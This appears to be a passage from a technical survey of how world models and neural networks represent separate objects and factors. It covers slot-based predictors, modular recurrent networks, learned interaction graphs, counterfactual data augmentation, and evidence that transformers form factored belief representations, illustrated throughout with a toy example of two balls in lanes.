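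Near-decomposability concerns links that are weak but always present, whereas local non-interaction concerns links that may be very strong but are absent from most states. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) points out that two real balls combine both cases, since they attract each other weakly all the time and affect each other strongly only when they collide. Ignoring a weak, constant link causes a small error in every state, while ignoring a strong, occasional one causes no error in most states but a large error when the objects interact.

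### Swapping recorded trajectories

An entangled learner can still profit from the states in which the balls do not interact. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* does this by building new training examples out of recorded ones:

1. For each recorded second, a detector decides which objects influenced each other's next state.
2. The program picks two recorded seconds, and an object that no other object influenced in either of them.
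3. It copies that object's present state, action and next state from one second into the other.
4. It runs the detector on the new scene, and keeps the scene only if the object is still independent there.

The last step matters because a swap can create an interaction. Suppose that in one recorded second A rolls from five to six while B rolls from two to three, and in another A rolls from eight to nine while B rolls from five to six. The balls are independent in both. Replacing B's motion in the first recording with its motion in the second puts both balls at the door and shows both rolling on, which can't happen.

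In a 100-second film, each ball is at the door for about ten seconds, and both are there together for about one. A perfect detector sets the collision aside, recombines the other 99 seconds into 9,801 pairs, and rejects the 81 that put both balls at the door, leaving 9,720 valid examples.

If the detector misses the door, the program makes all 10,000 pairs, and 100 of them have both balls at five, though only one of these is real. About 59 of the others show both balls rolling on, and about five show both stuck. A learner trained on this data will make confident but wrong predictions about the door. A longer film makes this worse, because the number of false door scenes grows with the square of the film's length, while the number of real ones grows only in proportion to it.

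Reporting an interaction where there is none does much less harm than missing a real one. It only reduces the number of swaps, and in the extreme case the learner is left with the original film. It is therefore sensible to set the detector to report too many interactions. The detector can be a hand-written rule, for example one based on the distance between objects, or a network whose internal weights show how much each object's prediction draws on each of the others. With a network, someone has to choose the weight below which an object counts as independent. Raising that threshold reduces false reports but misses more real interactions. Pitis and colleagues found that agents trained with swapped examples did clearly better on tasks where objects interact only some of the time.

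Swapping fails when objects share an influence. If one robot hand can push either ball, the next state of each ball depends on the hand, so the program can't move B into another scene without moving the hand that A also depends on. MoCoDA, the 2022 successor, avoids this problem by training a model with a separate rule for each ball and its parents, here the ball itself and the hand. It then chooses new starting scenes and uses the model to predict what happens next. An engineer can also choose which scenes to generate, such as those that a new task will require. Pitis and colleagues used MoCoDA to train a simulated robot on a task outside the range of its recorded data, where standard methods for learning from fixed data failed. However, every generated outcome contains the model's errors, whereas a swap reuses outcomes that occurred.

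### A rule for each object and messages between pairs

The other option is to build occasional interaction into the model. Thomas Kipf and colleagues did this in 2020 with contrastive structured world models, which later designs often use as a point of comparison. For K objects, the model works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture into K short vectors, one for each object.
2. For each ordered pair of objects, a small network g takes both vectors and produces a message from one to the other.
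3. The model adds up the messages that each object receives.
4. A second small network f takes the object's own vector, the action on it and the sum of its messages, and produces a change.
5. The model adds the change to the object's vector, which gives the prediction for the next moment.

In symbols, with z for an object's vector and a for the action on it,

z_i′ = z_i + f(z_i, a_i, Σ over j ≠ i of g(z_j, z_i)).

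Training brings each predicted vector close to the encoding of the picture that actually came next. An encoder that gave every picture the same vectors would make perfect predictions, so training also pushes the encodings of unrelated pictures at least a fixed distance away, which is the "contrastive" part.

All objects share f and all pairs share g, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't grow with K. More objects do require more computation, because each step uses K × (K − 1) messages, which is two for two balls, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred.

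The correct message between our balls is zero in 99 states out of 100, but training doesn't force it to be zero. A network trained on film of the oiled lanes can still learn to move A according to B's position. The messages let the model represent the door, but they also remove some of the protection against such errors that came from modelling the balls separately.

More recent predictors replace the messages with attention, in which each slot takes a weighted average of the others. In SlotFormer, each slot attends to all slots in all past frames. Seven slots over six frames give 42 vectors, so there are 42 × 42 = 1,764 pairs to score. In OCVP (Villar-Corrales and colleagues, 2023), each slot first attends to its own past, and then the slots within each frame attend to each other. This reduces the number of pairs to 7 × 36 + 6 × 49 = 546 and models an object's own motion separately from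 the influence of the others.

In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) compared OCVP with SlotFormer on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. A separate network answered the questions from the predicted slots, and got 83.1 percent right with OCVP and 79.4 percent with SlotFormer. Without the part of the training that reconstructs pictures from slots, accuracy fell to 80.1 percent with OCVP and 44.9 percent with SlotFormer. This suggests that separating an object's own motion from its interactions makes the model much less dependent on that training signal, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

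A model can also choose among several rules. In *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Mansouri and colleagues, 2023), a predictor updates the slots one at a time. It first compresses all the slots into a single summary vector. From that summary and the slot being updated, it selects one of five or seven small networks, which computes how the slot changes. Any number of objects can influence a slot, but only through the compressed summary.

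Nguyen and colleagues compared their model with one that lets slots interact only in pairs and with SlotFormer, where all slots interact. They used PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the player places a ball to make two objects touch. On new versions of familiar puzzles, their model scored 82.9, the pairwise model 80.5 and SlotFormer 76.4. On types of puzzle absent from training, the scores were 57.4, 42.6 and 42.5 respectively. How slots communicate therefore mattered much more on unfamiliar types of puzzle.

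Some changes have causes outside the scene, such as an unseen hand that pushes a ball. World models often handle these with a latent action, a code for the changes between two frames that the earlier frame doesn't explain. Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Particle World Models*, argue that a single code for the whole frame can't naturally separate several local events. If a hand may push, stop or ignore each of ten balls, a single code has to distinguish 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, whereas a separate code for each ball needs only three values. Their model represents a scene as particles, vectors that each hold the position, size, depth and appearance of a small region, and learns one code for each particle.

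### Modules that are separate by default

Goyal and colleagues built their recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs) in 2019 and did not assign one vector to each object. RIMs are a set of small recurrent networks, which are networks that carry a memory from one moment to the next. Each has its own parameters. At every time step:

1. Each module compares its memory with the parts of the input, plus an empty dummy part, and divides its attention among them.
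2. The modules that give the least attention to the dummy become active, for example four out of six.
3. Each active module updates its memory with its own rule, using the input it attended to. The others keep their memories unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the memories of all the modules and add what they find to their own.

In an ordinary recurrent network, every memory cell can affect every other. To represent k separate processes, training would have to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of the connections to exactly zero: half of them for two balls, or nine tenths for ten. Goyal and colleagues therefore start with separate modules and let training add communication between them.

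In one test, a network read a short sequence, waited through blank inputs and then had to reproduce the sequence. After training with 50 blanks, RIMs made no errors with 200. The error was 3.56 for a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) with the same size of memory, and 0.54 for a transformer. In a second test, networks learned to recognise digits by reading 14 × 14 images pixel by pixel, and were then tested on larger images. At 24 × 24, RIMs with four of six modules active recognised 38.1 percent of the digits, and the best rival recognised 27.8 percent. With five modules active, RIMs recognised only 22.1 percent, a lower share than four of the six rivals did, so the result depended heavily on how many modules the engineer chose to keep active.

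The test closest to our lanes used films of bouncing balls, which move independently except when they collide. The networks were given 15 frames and predicted the next 35. RIMs predicted the motion better than an LSTM when trained on four balls and tested on six to eight, and also the other way round. Doubling the LSTM's memory barely changed the gap, so lack of capacity does not seem to explain it. The experiment compares separate modules with a single recurrent memory, so it gives little evidence of how they would do against later slot models.

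### Learning which objects interact

In the models above, any two objects can interact, and training sets how strongly. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a graph of links between objects that can change at every moment. An object's next state is the result of its own rule plus a sum of interaction terms, one for each object linked to it at that moment. For ball A, this sum has no terms until B is at the door. The model also separates an object's changing properties, such as position, from its fixed ones, such as mass, and interactions can alter only the changing ones.

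Feng, Lippe and Magliacane tried two ways to find the links between objects. In one, a network takes the states of two objects and outputs the probability of a link between them, and the model switches the link on or off accordingly. The other tests conditional independence by checking whether the state of one object improves the prediction of the other. On simple animated shapes, both gave graphs closer to the true ones than a method that infers the links from attention weights after training.

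The researchers also replaced the learned graph with one that always links every object to every other. On Libero, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, the success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.63, and from 0.70 to 0.52 on new combinations of objects. Removing the division into changing and constant properties lowered the two rates by only 0.04 and 0.06. In a related Libero test, the results varied by about 0.14, so a drop of 0.18 is good but not conclusive evidence that leaving links out helps.

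Nam and colleagues leave the links between objects open and change the training task so that the model has to use them. Their model, C-JEPA, receives several frames that a pretrained encoder has turned into slots. During training, it hides some objects in every frame except the earliest. It replaces each hidden slot with a placeholder made from the object's earliest slot, which identifies the missing object, and a code for the time. The predictor fills in the hidden slots and predicts the future ones, and training reduces the squared error on both. After training, the model receives the slots for every object and predicts only future slots.

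An ordinary predictor can do well most of the time by continuing each ball's motion. This is harder when ball A's motion is hidden, and a sudden change in ball B's motion then becomes useful evidence about where A was. The gain was largest on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if an object had been absent. The table shows the percentage of these questions answered correctly with each of two slot encoders.

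| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

Hiding objects helped in both columns, but with the SAVi encoder, hiding four of the seven slots was worse than hiding none. The best number to hide therefore depends on the encoder and must be found by trial. In robot planning, hiding objects let a model with a handful of slots nearly match one that uses 196 image patches.

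Nam and colleagues prove that a predictor can't reach the lowest possible error if it ignores the objects that carry information about a hidden one. The result follows almost directly from how they define those objects, and it doesn't require the objects to interact. For example, if one motor shakes both lanes, B's film is the best evidence about a hidden A. The researchers accept this and state that "causal" in the name refers to stable predictive links, not proven causes.

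Hiding an object changes what the model sees but not what happens in the film, so Resani and Shi (2026) use a simulator instead in *Do-JEPA*. The simulator saves a scene and runs it forward twice with the same random events, once with an action and once without. Any difference between the two futures is the effect of the action, and their model learns to predict that difference. On our table, we would push A in one copy of the scene and leave it alone in the other. If B's path differs, the push has affected B through the door.

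The order in which objects respond then shows the route of the effect. Resani and Shi tested this on four objects arranged in a ring, each of which affects the next. A model trained without this signal scored only 0.624 at ranking true links above false ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model trained with it scored 0.975, and a simple threshold picked out exactly the four links of the ring in all three runs. But that model predicted the immediate effect of an action less accurately, with an error of 0.0137 instead of 0.0033.

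The method's accuracy depends on how often the camera takes a picture. If A hits B and B hits C between two pictures, the second picture shows that both B and C have moved, and nobody can tell whether A hit C directly. In a ring of six objects, the score for recovering direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.549 when two steps of the chain happened between pictures, and to 0.337 when four did. The error in predicting the next scene hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at that error would not have noticed the drop. The method also needs a simulator that can save and restore a scene exactly, so it can't be used on ordinary film.

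### Influence in one direction

Interactions can be one-way. Suppose we close the door, and the operator brakes lane A whenever B is at seven. B now influences A, but A does not influence B, so we can predict B alone and then predict A from its own state and the record of B.

*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find such an arrangement inside a single large model. It represents the parts as transducers, which are machines with memory that read one sequence and output another, one step at a time. Two transducers can be combined by feeding the outputs of the first into the second. The probability of a joint step is then the product of the two machines' probabilities, and the number of joint memory states is the product of their numbers of states. The paper looks for ways to split a combined transducer back into its parts.

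A set of variables forms a separate downstream part if, given the present state of its memory and its future inputs, the past provides no further information about its future. Boyd and colleagues call any such further information Intransducibility, and test whether it is zero. Their algorithm looks for the smallest set that passes the test, removes it as a module, and repeats the search on the remaining variables until no more modules can be removed.

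One example is a solar-powered Mars rover. The camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so image and position can be separated from the rest first. The battery can't be separated on its own because its efficiency depends on the temperature inside the rover, and the temperature can't be because the heater depends on the battery. The two therefore form one module. The weather is then separated as another, since no command affects it. During the day, when only the position matters, an engineer can keep only the navigation module. At night, when the rover stands still and has to stay warm, the engineer can drop navigation and keep the other modules.

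When nobody can observe the memories, a second test uses only the recorded sequences. If B drives A, then given B's past, A's past carries no information about B's future. But A's future stops do carry information about where B was earlier, even when we know A's past. Boyd and colleagues call this dependence Acausality, because a machine that produced B from A would need A's future stops as input.

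With the door open, both tests fail whichever ball is treated as the output of the other, so the algorithm would keep the balls in one module. They collide only about once every hundred seconds, but the tests require exact zeros over the whole history. The method therefore treats a network with occasional collisions as one indivisible part, just as it would if the parts interacted all the time. Boyd and colleagues note that the method doesn't yet handle feedback, that the tests need probabilities over long histories, which may be impractical to compute, and that the paper contains no experiments. There may also be several smallest sets to choose from, and the resulting modules depend on the choice.

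### Scenes without clear objects

If we fill the lanes with water or sand, there is no obvious list of objects on which to build a graph. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DDP-WM*, divide the picture into the parts that are about to change and the parts that are not. They start from a pretrained network that describes each small patch of the picture by a vector of features. Their model then works in four stages:

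1. Each patch gathers information from earlier frames, which shows how things are moving.
2. A small network uses the action to predict which patches will change noticeably.
3. A larger network predicts the new features of those patches only.
4. Every other patch receives a small correction, computed from the newly predicted ones.

In the last stage, the changing patches affect the background, but not the other way round. The design does not require specifying the number of objects, and it worked on a rope and granular material as well as solid blocks. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, it needed about a ninth of the computation of a model that processes every patch alike, and it reached the goal in 98 percent of attempts, compared with 90 percent for that model.

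The most informative result comes from removing stage 4, which corrects the background features copied from one frame to the next. Without this correction, success on Push-T fell from 98 percent to 70 percent, even though the background doesn't move. Short-term prediction error hardly explains the drop. Five steps ahead, the version without the correction got 427 pixels wrong, compared with 361 for the full model and 524 for the model that processes everything.

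Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to the pretrained network computing each patch's features from the whole picture, so that the features of an empty patch of table shift slightly when the block moves. If the model copies the old values, the predicted distance to the goal jumps as the planner varies its actions, and the search for a good action gets stuck. The table's features depend on the block even though the table itself doesn't. A modeller who divides a learned representation to match the physical scene can therefore leave out links that the representation contains.

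### Do modules specialise as intended?

Designers who give a network separate modules usually hope that each will take on one object or one rule. Goyal and colleagues offer some evidence of this from the copying task, where a different set of modules was active while the network waited than while it read the sequence. Because those modules divided the task by phase, the result doesn't show that one module would follow one ball.

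Sarthak Mittal and colleagues tested the hope more directly in 2022, using data generated from known rules so that they could check which module handled which rule. They compared undivided networks, modular networks that had to learn how to divide the work, and modular networks that were given the correct division. The networks given the correct division did best, and their lead grew with the number of rules. Those that learned the division themselves did much worse. Some of their modules went almost unused, and others handled a mixture of rules. The modular structure was useful, but ordinary training often failed to find the right way to use it. Boopathy and colleagues later ran into the same difficulty, and their modular networks needed an extra step before training.

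Resani and Shi found a more striking failure in a ring of four objects, where each action struck one object. Their model also had three nuisance slots, variables that correlated with the action in training but had no part in the physics. They restricted the model to sending each action into a single slot, hoping this would make it find the struck object, but it sent the action to a nuisance slot in every test case. Adding training to predict the action's effect did not help, because the model could pass the effect from any slot to wherever it was needed. The model found the right object only with direct supervision based on which object responded first, and then it did so in 99.95 percent of cases.

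In that experiment, the model with the lowest prediction error, 0.0027, sent the action to all the slots at once, but the model that had learned the correct entry point had an error of 0.0034. Limiting how many slots an action may enter doesn't determine which slot it enters, and a model that predicts well can still route an action through the wrong one.

The name of a network component can be misleading about whether it records interactions between objects. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that gives each slot a "causality score" and concentrates on the slots with high scores. They note that the scores are learned relevance weights and do not identify causes. The scores also do not record which objects interact, because every slot can attend to every other in the part of the model that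 predicts the next scene.

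## Networks that separate factors without being built to

Networks with no slots, modules or graphs sometimes keep independent factors apart. Networks built with separate modules don't always divide the work as their designers intended. Whether a given network separates factors depends on how separation is defined.

### Three degrees of separation

A neuron, in an artificial network, is one of the numbers that a layer computes. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and that they respond to the positions a and b of the two balls as follows:

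neuron 1 = a + 0.2b, neuron 2 = 0.2a + b.

When ball A is at 3 and ball B is at 7, the neurons' activations are 4.4 and 7.6. Both neurons respond to both balls, but the balls are linearly separable in this code. The weighted sum (neuron 1 − 0.2 × neuron 2) / 0.96 gives exactly 3, the position of A. If one ball moves, a viewer can also tell which one it was from which neuron changed more.

The table compares this code with two stricter ones. Each pair of numbers gives the changes in neurons 1 and 2 when a ball rolls forward one position.

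| Code | Ball A rolls | Ball B rolls | Linearly separable | Orthogonal | Disjoint neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Rotated | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | Yes | Yes | No |
| One neuron per ball | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These differences matter when erasing ball A from the network without affecting ball B. With one neuron per ball, switching off neuron 1 is enough. In the rotated code, switching off either neuron damages the signals for both balls, but removing all activity along A's direction erases A and leaves B intact, because the two directions are at right angles. In the overlapping code, removing activity along A's direction also weakens B's signal by 8 percent. Erasing A without affecting B is still possible, but it requires knowing B's direction too, to solve for both positions, set A's to zero and recompute the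 neurons' activity.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use this kind of erasure to test whether a network separates two functions. They look for a transformation of a layer's activity that puts each function in its own block of numbers and everything else in a third block. Depending on the degree of separation they are testing, the transformation may only reorder the neurons, may also rotate the space, or may be any invertible linear map that does not stretch some directions far more than others. Without the limit on stretching, a map could pull apart two directions that are almost parallel, and nearly any two functions would count as separate. They then set one function's block to zero, transform back and let the network carry on. They count the functions as separate if erasing each one's block damages that function and spares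 the other.

They trained recurrent networks on 11 small tasks from neuroscience and compared two tasks that share no computation. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. Some networks had softplus neurons, whose output can grow without limit, and others had tanh neurons, whose output levels off at both ends. The scores below measure how selective the damage was, where 0 means not selective.

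| Where the two tasks were separated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linearly separable subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network largely separated the two tasks, but along directions that did not line up with single neurons. The tasks therefore looked mixed when neurons were examined one at a time, and even a search for the best assignment of neurons to tasks scored only 0.08.

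Saha and colleagues found the same ordering in Swin-Base, a pretrained image network, when they separated what a picture shows from its artistic style. They looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours within each block and counted how many shared its style. The style block returned 1.1 times as many as the content block with reordering alone, 7.2 times as many with rotations, and 16.1 times as many with general linear maps. No linear map retrieved style well from ResNets, an older family of image networks.

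The image results are weaker evidence than the erasures, because the researchers did not check whether removing a block changes what the network does. They also trained the transformation on pairs of pictures that matched in content or in style, so the method can only confirm a division that someone already has in mind.

Brains seem to use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal codes as well. Lindsey and Issa (2023), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, report that signals for an object's pose and background become more separate from signals for its identity in higher regions of the monkey visual cortex. They also compared many vision networks with neural and behavioural data from monkeys and humans. The networks that kept lighting, background, viewpoint and pose in non-overlapping subspaces tended to match best. Networks whose responses ignored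 pose and viewpoint tended to match worse, so a good match seems to depend on storing these properties separately rather than discarding them.

### What a predictor has to remember

Saha and colleagues look for a division in a trained network, while Shai and colleagues work out from the training data which division a good predictor could use. The latter argument applies to a learner that receives only a stream of symbols, and a change to the lanes example illustrates it.

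Suppose each lane has only two positions. Every second, a ball at position one rolls to position two with probability 0.5, and a ball at position two drops into its chute with probability 0.5, making a click and returning to position one. There is no camera, only a recorder that writes one letter per second: W if both chutes click, X if only chute A clicks, Y if only chute B clicks, and Z if neither does. Such symbols are called tokens, and language models are trained to predict the next one.

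At the start, each ball is equally likely to be at either position, and the recorder writes X. A has clicked, so it is at position one. B's silence had probability 0.75, so B is now at position two with probability 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. If the next letter is Z, the probability of position two rises to 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B.

These probabilities contain all the information in past letters about future ones. Shai and colleagues call them the predictive vector. A perfect predictor can treat two histories with the same predictive vector as identical, because they lead to the same forecasts.

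For both balls together, the predictive vector lists the probabilities of the four arrangements. Each letter has a table whose entries give the probability of going from one arrangement to another while producing that letter. To update the vector, we multiply it by the table for the letter just produced and rescale the result to add up to one. In this example, every table entry is a term for ball A times a term for ball B. If the old vector is also the product of a belief about A and a belief about B, the sum over old arrangements splits into a sum for A times a sum for B, as it did for forecasts of any length. The new vector is then also a product, and so is every later one. A listener can therefore update separate beliefs about A and B without losing any information.

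The argument requires the factors to be conditionally independent given the token, which is weaker than requiring that they not interact. If A's click jolts lane B and makes B more likely to move in that same second, the balls interact, because B's next state depends on A. But the recorder's letter shows whether A clicked, so the table for each letter is still a product and the two beliefs stay separate. A recorder that wrote only the number of clicks would link the beliefs, as the counter showing the sum of the balls' positions did.

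Let x be the probability that A is at position two, and y the same probability for B. A joint code stores the four products (1 − x)(1 − y), (1 − x)y, x(1 − y) and xy. As the letters arrive, these vary in three dimensions, one each for x, y and xy. A factored code stores the same knowledge using only x and y, which takes two dimensions.

If five factors each need a vector of three numbers, a joint vector for all five has 3⁵ = 243 entries, and because the entries are normalised, it varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate vectors vary in two dimensions each, or 10 in total. Shai and colleagues' "factored world hypothesis" is that transformers are biased towards separate vectors, with each factor in its own orthogonal subspace, even when the joint vector would predict better.

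### Five hidden factors in a small transformer

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues generated data from five such factors. Three have three hidden states and emit one of three symbols. The other two also need three numbers each, although no finite list of hidden states can reproduce them, and they emit one of four symbols. Each combination of five symbols is a single token, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The network receives only the token's number, with no indication that it stands for five symbols.

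Researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 120 numbers per token position to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens. Before training, about 100 directions were needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in its last layer. After training, the number settled at 11. A factored code would need 10, and a joint code would need 135 of its 242 dimensions. A network with 120 numbers per position has no room for the full joint code, so the stronger evidence is that a network with 480, which does have room, also learned the small code. Using sequences of 33 or 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

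A linear readout recovered the beliefs about all five factors from the network's activity. Shai and colleagues point out that this alone does not show that the network encodes the factors orthogonally, since a linear readout also works on overlapping codes like the first one in the table of ball codes. To test this, they varied the symbols of one factor while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions of activity changed. The number of directions used by each factor added up to 14, and the five factors together used 12, so the factors shared few directions.

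However, directions can be distinct without being at right angles. The overlapping code for the balls would pass the counting test because it has one direction per ball and two in total. The researchers also measured the angles, using an overlap score that is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one lies inside the other. (The overlapping ball code scores 0.15.) During training, the score fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two directions of each factor, the number the theory assigns to it.

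The separation begins in the transformer's first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table. After training, about 12 directions in that table were important. Storing the five symbols separately takes 12 directions, two for each factor with three symbols and three for each factor with four.

### Factored codes that lose information

These results might show only that the network found the best solution. To test whether it would choose a factored code even when that code wasn't the best, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. In the recorder example, a ball can't click two seconds in a row, because it has to roll back to position two first. If the record shows A clicking twice in a row, at least one of the two letters is false, and so is whatever that letter implied about B. Evidence about A therefore changes how much to trust the evidence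 about B, and a pair of separate beliefs can't represent this.

The researchers tried replacing between 0.1 and 50 percent of tokens. At every rate, the network first shrank its activity to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and later expanded it to recover the lost information. At rates of 5 percent or less, the final code was close to the one learned without noise. At 50 percent, the final code used many more dimensions but still resembled the factored code more than the joint one.

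Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward factored codes that is built into the architecture. A more modest explanation is that the separate beliefs hold most of the useful information in very few directions, so ordinary training learns them first and learns the links between factors later, because the links improve predictions less. Both explanations imply that a network will often use a factored code at some point in training, but they differ on whether it will keep that code when the links matter and training is long.

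The experiment also does not show that factoring saves data. Each training step used a batch of 25,000 sequences, so a few hundred steps used millions.

Results for recurrent networks were less clear. In a plain recurrent network with 32 numbers in its state, 10 directions captured 95 percent of the variation, much like in the transformer. With 64 numbers, it took about 16 directions, and LSTMs spread their activity over more directions even with 32 numbers. A linear readout could recover the five factors from all of these networks. A recurrent network with 256 numbers, enough for the joint code, still ended up closer to the factored code than to the joint one. Shai and colleagues do not know why the architectures differ.

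### From synthetic tokens to ordinary text

The five factors were small, and the researchers knew exactly what they were, but nobody has a list of the factors in English. In two later studies, researchers tried to get closer to real text.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring. At each token it kept its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved around the ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone. A linear readout from this transformer explained 49 percent of the variation in the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the whole procedure. The readout identified the current state correctly 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent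 for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent for guessing.

Most of this did not require the network to learn how the variable moves. A control network, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any state at random, still explained 41 percent. Each token gives some evidence about the current state, and a run of about 20 tokens often gives enough to infer it.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, for groups of internal features that together behave like probabilities over three or more hidden states. The search method had recovered all five factors from a small transformer trained on synthetic data, and it found 13 candidate groups in Gemma. The main test checked whether a group's probabilities predicted the next token better than its best single feature. Five groups passed on at least one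 of two sets of samples, while none of three control groups made from random features did. When Levinson tried to steer the model's text by changing these features, the control groups did about as well as most of the real ones. Only one group, which seems to track grammatical person, did well on both tests, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

These two studies test whether a network tracks a hidden variable in text, but not whether it keeps two hidden variables in separate subspaces, as the factored world hypothesis predicts.

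### Moving objects without slots

The closest test with objects is an earlier paper, *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2024). It compared Kipf's contrastive structured world model, which has a vector for each object, with a version that has a single undivided vector and is trained on the same signal. The comparison used five sets of simulated videos: cubes on a grid, three bodies attracting each other, four flat shapes that move, turn and change size, and two sets of realistically rendered objects that collide.

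The undivided model predicted the objects' motion about as well as the slotted one, and sometimes better. The score was the share of test videos for which the correct final state, out of 1,000 candidates, was the closest to the model's prediction. Because each model was scored against its own encoding of the videos, the two had different targets, and small differences in score mean little.

Saanum and colleagues tested whether the undivided model had separated the objects. They showed it pairs of pictures in which a single object had changed, and trained a linear classifier to identify that object from the change in the model's internal representation. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of training data. With the most data, the classifier was right almost every time for the cubes and the three bodies, and about 70 percent of the time on the harder videos. With untrained networks, it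 did only slightly better than guessing.

Predicting the next state was crucial to separating the objects. A model with the same kind of encoder that learned only to match each picture with an altered copy of itself barely separated them. Models trained to redraw pictures also separated objects more when they had to predict the next picture instead of reproducing the current one. On the rendered videos, though, the model that only reproduced pictures drew new arrangements better, despite its much lower score for separating objects. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a model has found the objects. Lachapelle and colleagues' experiments with unrestricted decoders led to the same conclusion.

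The objects never became more than linearly separable in the model's representation. Many neurons responded to several objects, and Saanum and colleagues argue that this overlap can be useful. In the undivided model, pushing the red cube in one direction changed the representation in much the same way as pushing the blue cube in that direction. What the model learns about one object's motion might therefore carry over to the others. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test whether models generalise better when their representations of different objects overlap more.

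The comparison also puts the slotted model at a disadvantage. If a push changes slot one for the red cube and slot two for the blue cube, the two changes occupy different entries of the full vector and look unrelated, even if they are identical within each slot. A slotted model updates every slot with the same small network, so what it learns about one object applies to the others, whereas the undivided model has to learn that one rule fits several objects.

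### The range of joint values

Saanum and colleagues' networks separated objects without giving them separate neurons. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ask when a network will separate factors more strictly, devoting each neuron to one factor. Earlier theory had shown that this happens if the factors are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues show that it depends mainly on which combinations of the factors' extreme values occur at all, and that independence is not necessary.

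The networks must reproduce their inputs exactly, using neurons whose values are never negative and as little energy as possible. Energy is the average squared activity of the neurons plus the squared size of the connections, but only activity affects whether factors mix. In the example of the ten-position lanes, the balls' positions a and b, measured from the middle, each run from −4.5 to 4.5. A neuron for ball A alone must add 4.5 to a to avoid going below zero, and a neuron for ball B must add the same to b. A mixed neuron that responds to a + b must add 9, because both balls can be at the start at once.

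A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its average, and its average here is the constant. When the balls are uncorrelated, the variance of a + b is the sum of the two separate variances, so the mixed and separate arrangements differ only in their constants. The squared constants total 9² = 81 for the mixed neuron and 4.5² + 4.5² = 40.5 for the separate neurons, so the separate neurons have lower total average squared activity.

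Now suppose the balls are never both near the start or both near the end. Removing the scenes where their positions add up to 4 or less, or to 18 or more, leaves 88 of the 100. The mixed neuron then needs a constant of only 6, and its cost falls to 36. The missing scenes also make the balls' positions slightly negatively correlated, which lowers the cost a little further, so mixing now has a lower cost than using separate neurons. If only the six most extreme scenes are missing, the constant is 7 and the cost is 49, so separate neurons still have the lower cost.

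In general, the best code gives each neuron a single factor if the set of joint values that occur is close enough to a full rectangle. Dorrell and colleagues derive the exact condition, which depends on the extremes of the range and the correlations between pairs of factors. If every corner of the rectangle occurs, the factors get separate neurons no matter how strongly they are correlated. In one of the paper's tests, removing a single data point near a corner turned a separated code into a mixed one.

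The theory is about linear networks, but nonlinear ones behaved similarly in experiments. One network received pictures with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places within that region. When the researchers removed combinations of region and place from the corners of this nine-by-nine range, the neurons mixed the two answers. Removing the diagonal changed the data more drastically but did not cause mixing. Correlations that left the range rectangular caused less mixing than missing corners did, even when the two answers were equally dependent statistically. Without the constraints on energy and negative activity, the network did not separate the answers at all.

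The same account fits two seemingly conflicting studies of grid cells, neurons that fire in a regular pattern of places as an animal moves around. After the animals learned where rewards were, the cells still coded only position in one study, but their firing patterns warped towards the rewards in the other. Position and reward were correlated in both, but some combinations of the two were impossible only in the second study. Dorrell and colleagues trained a simulated network to track its own position and its distance from a reward. Separate neurons represented position and reward as long as some rooms had rewards in random places, and the two mixed only when every room had rewards in the same fixed places.

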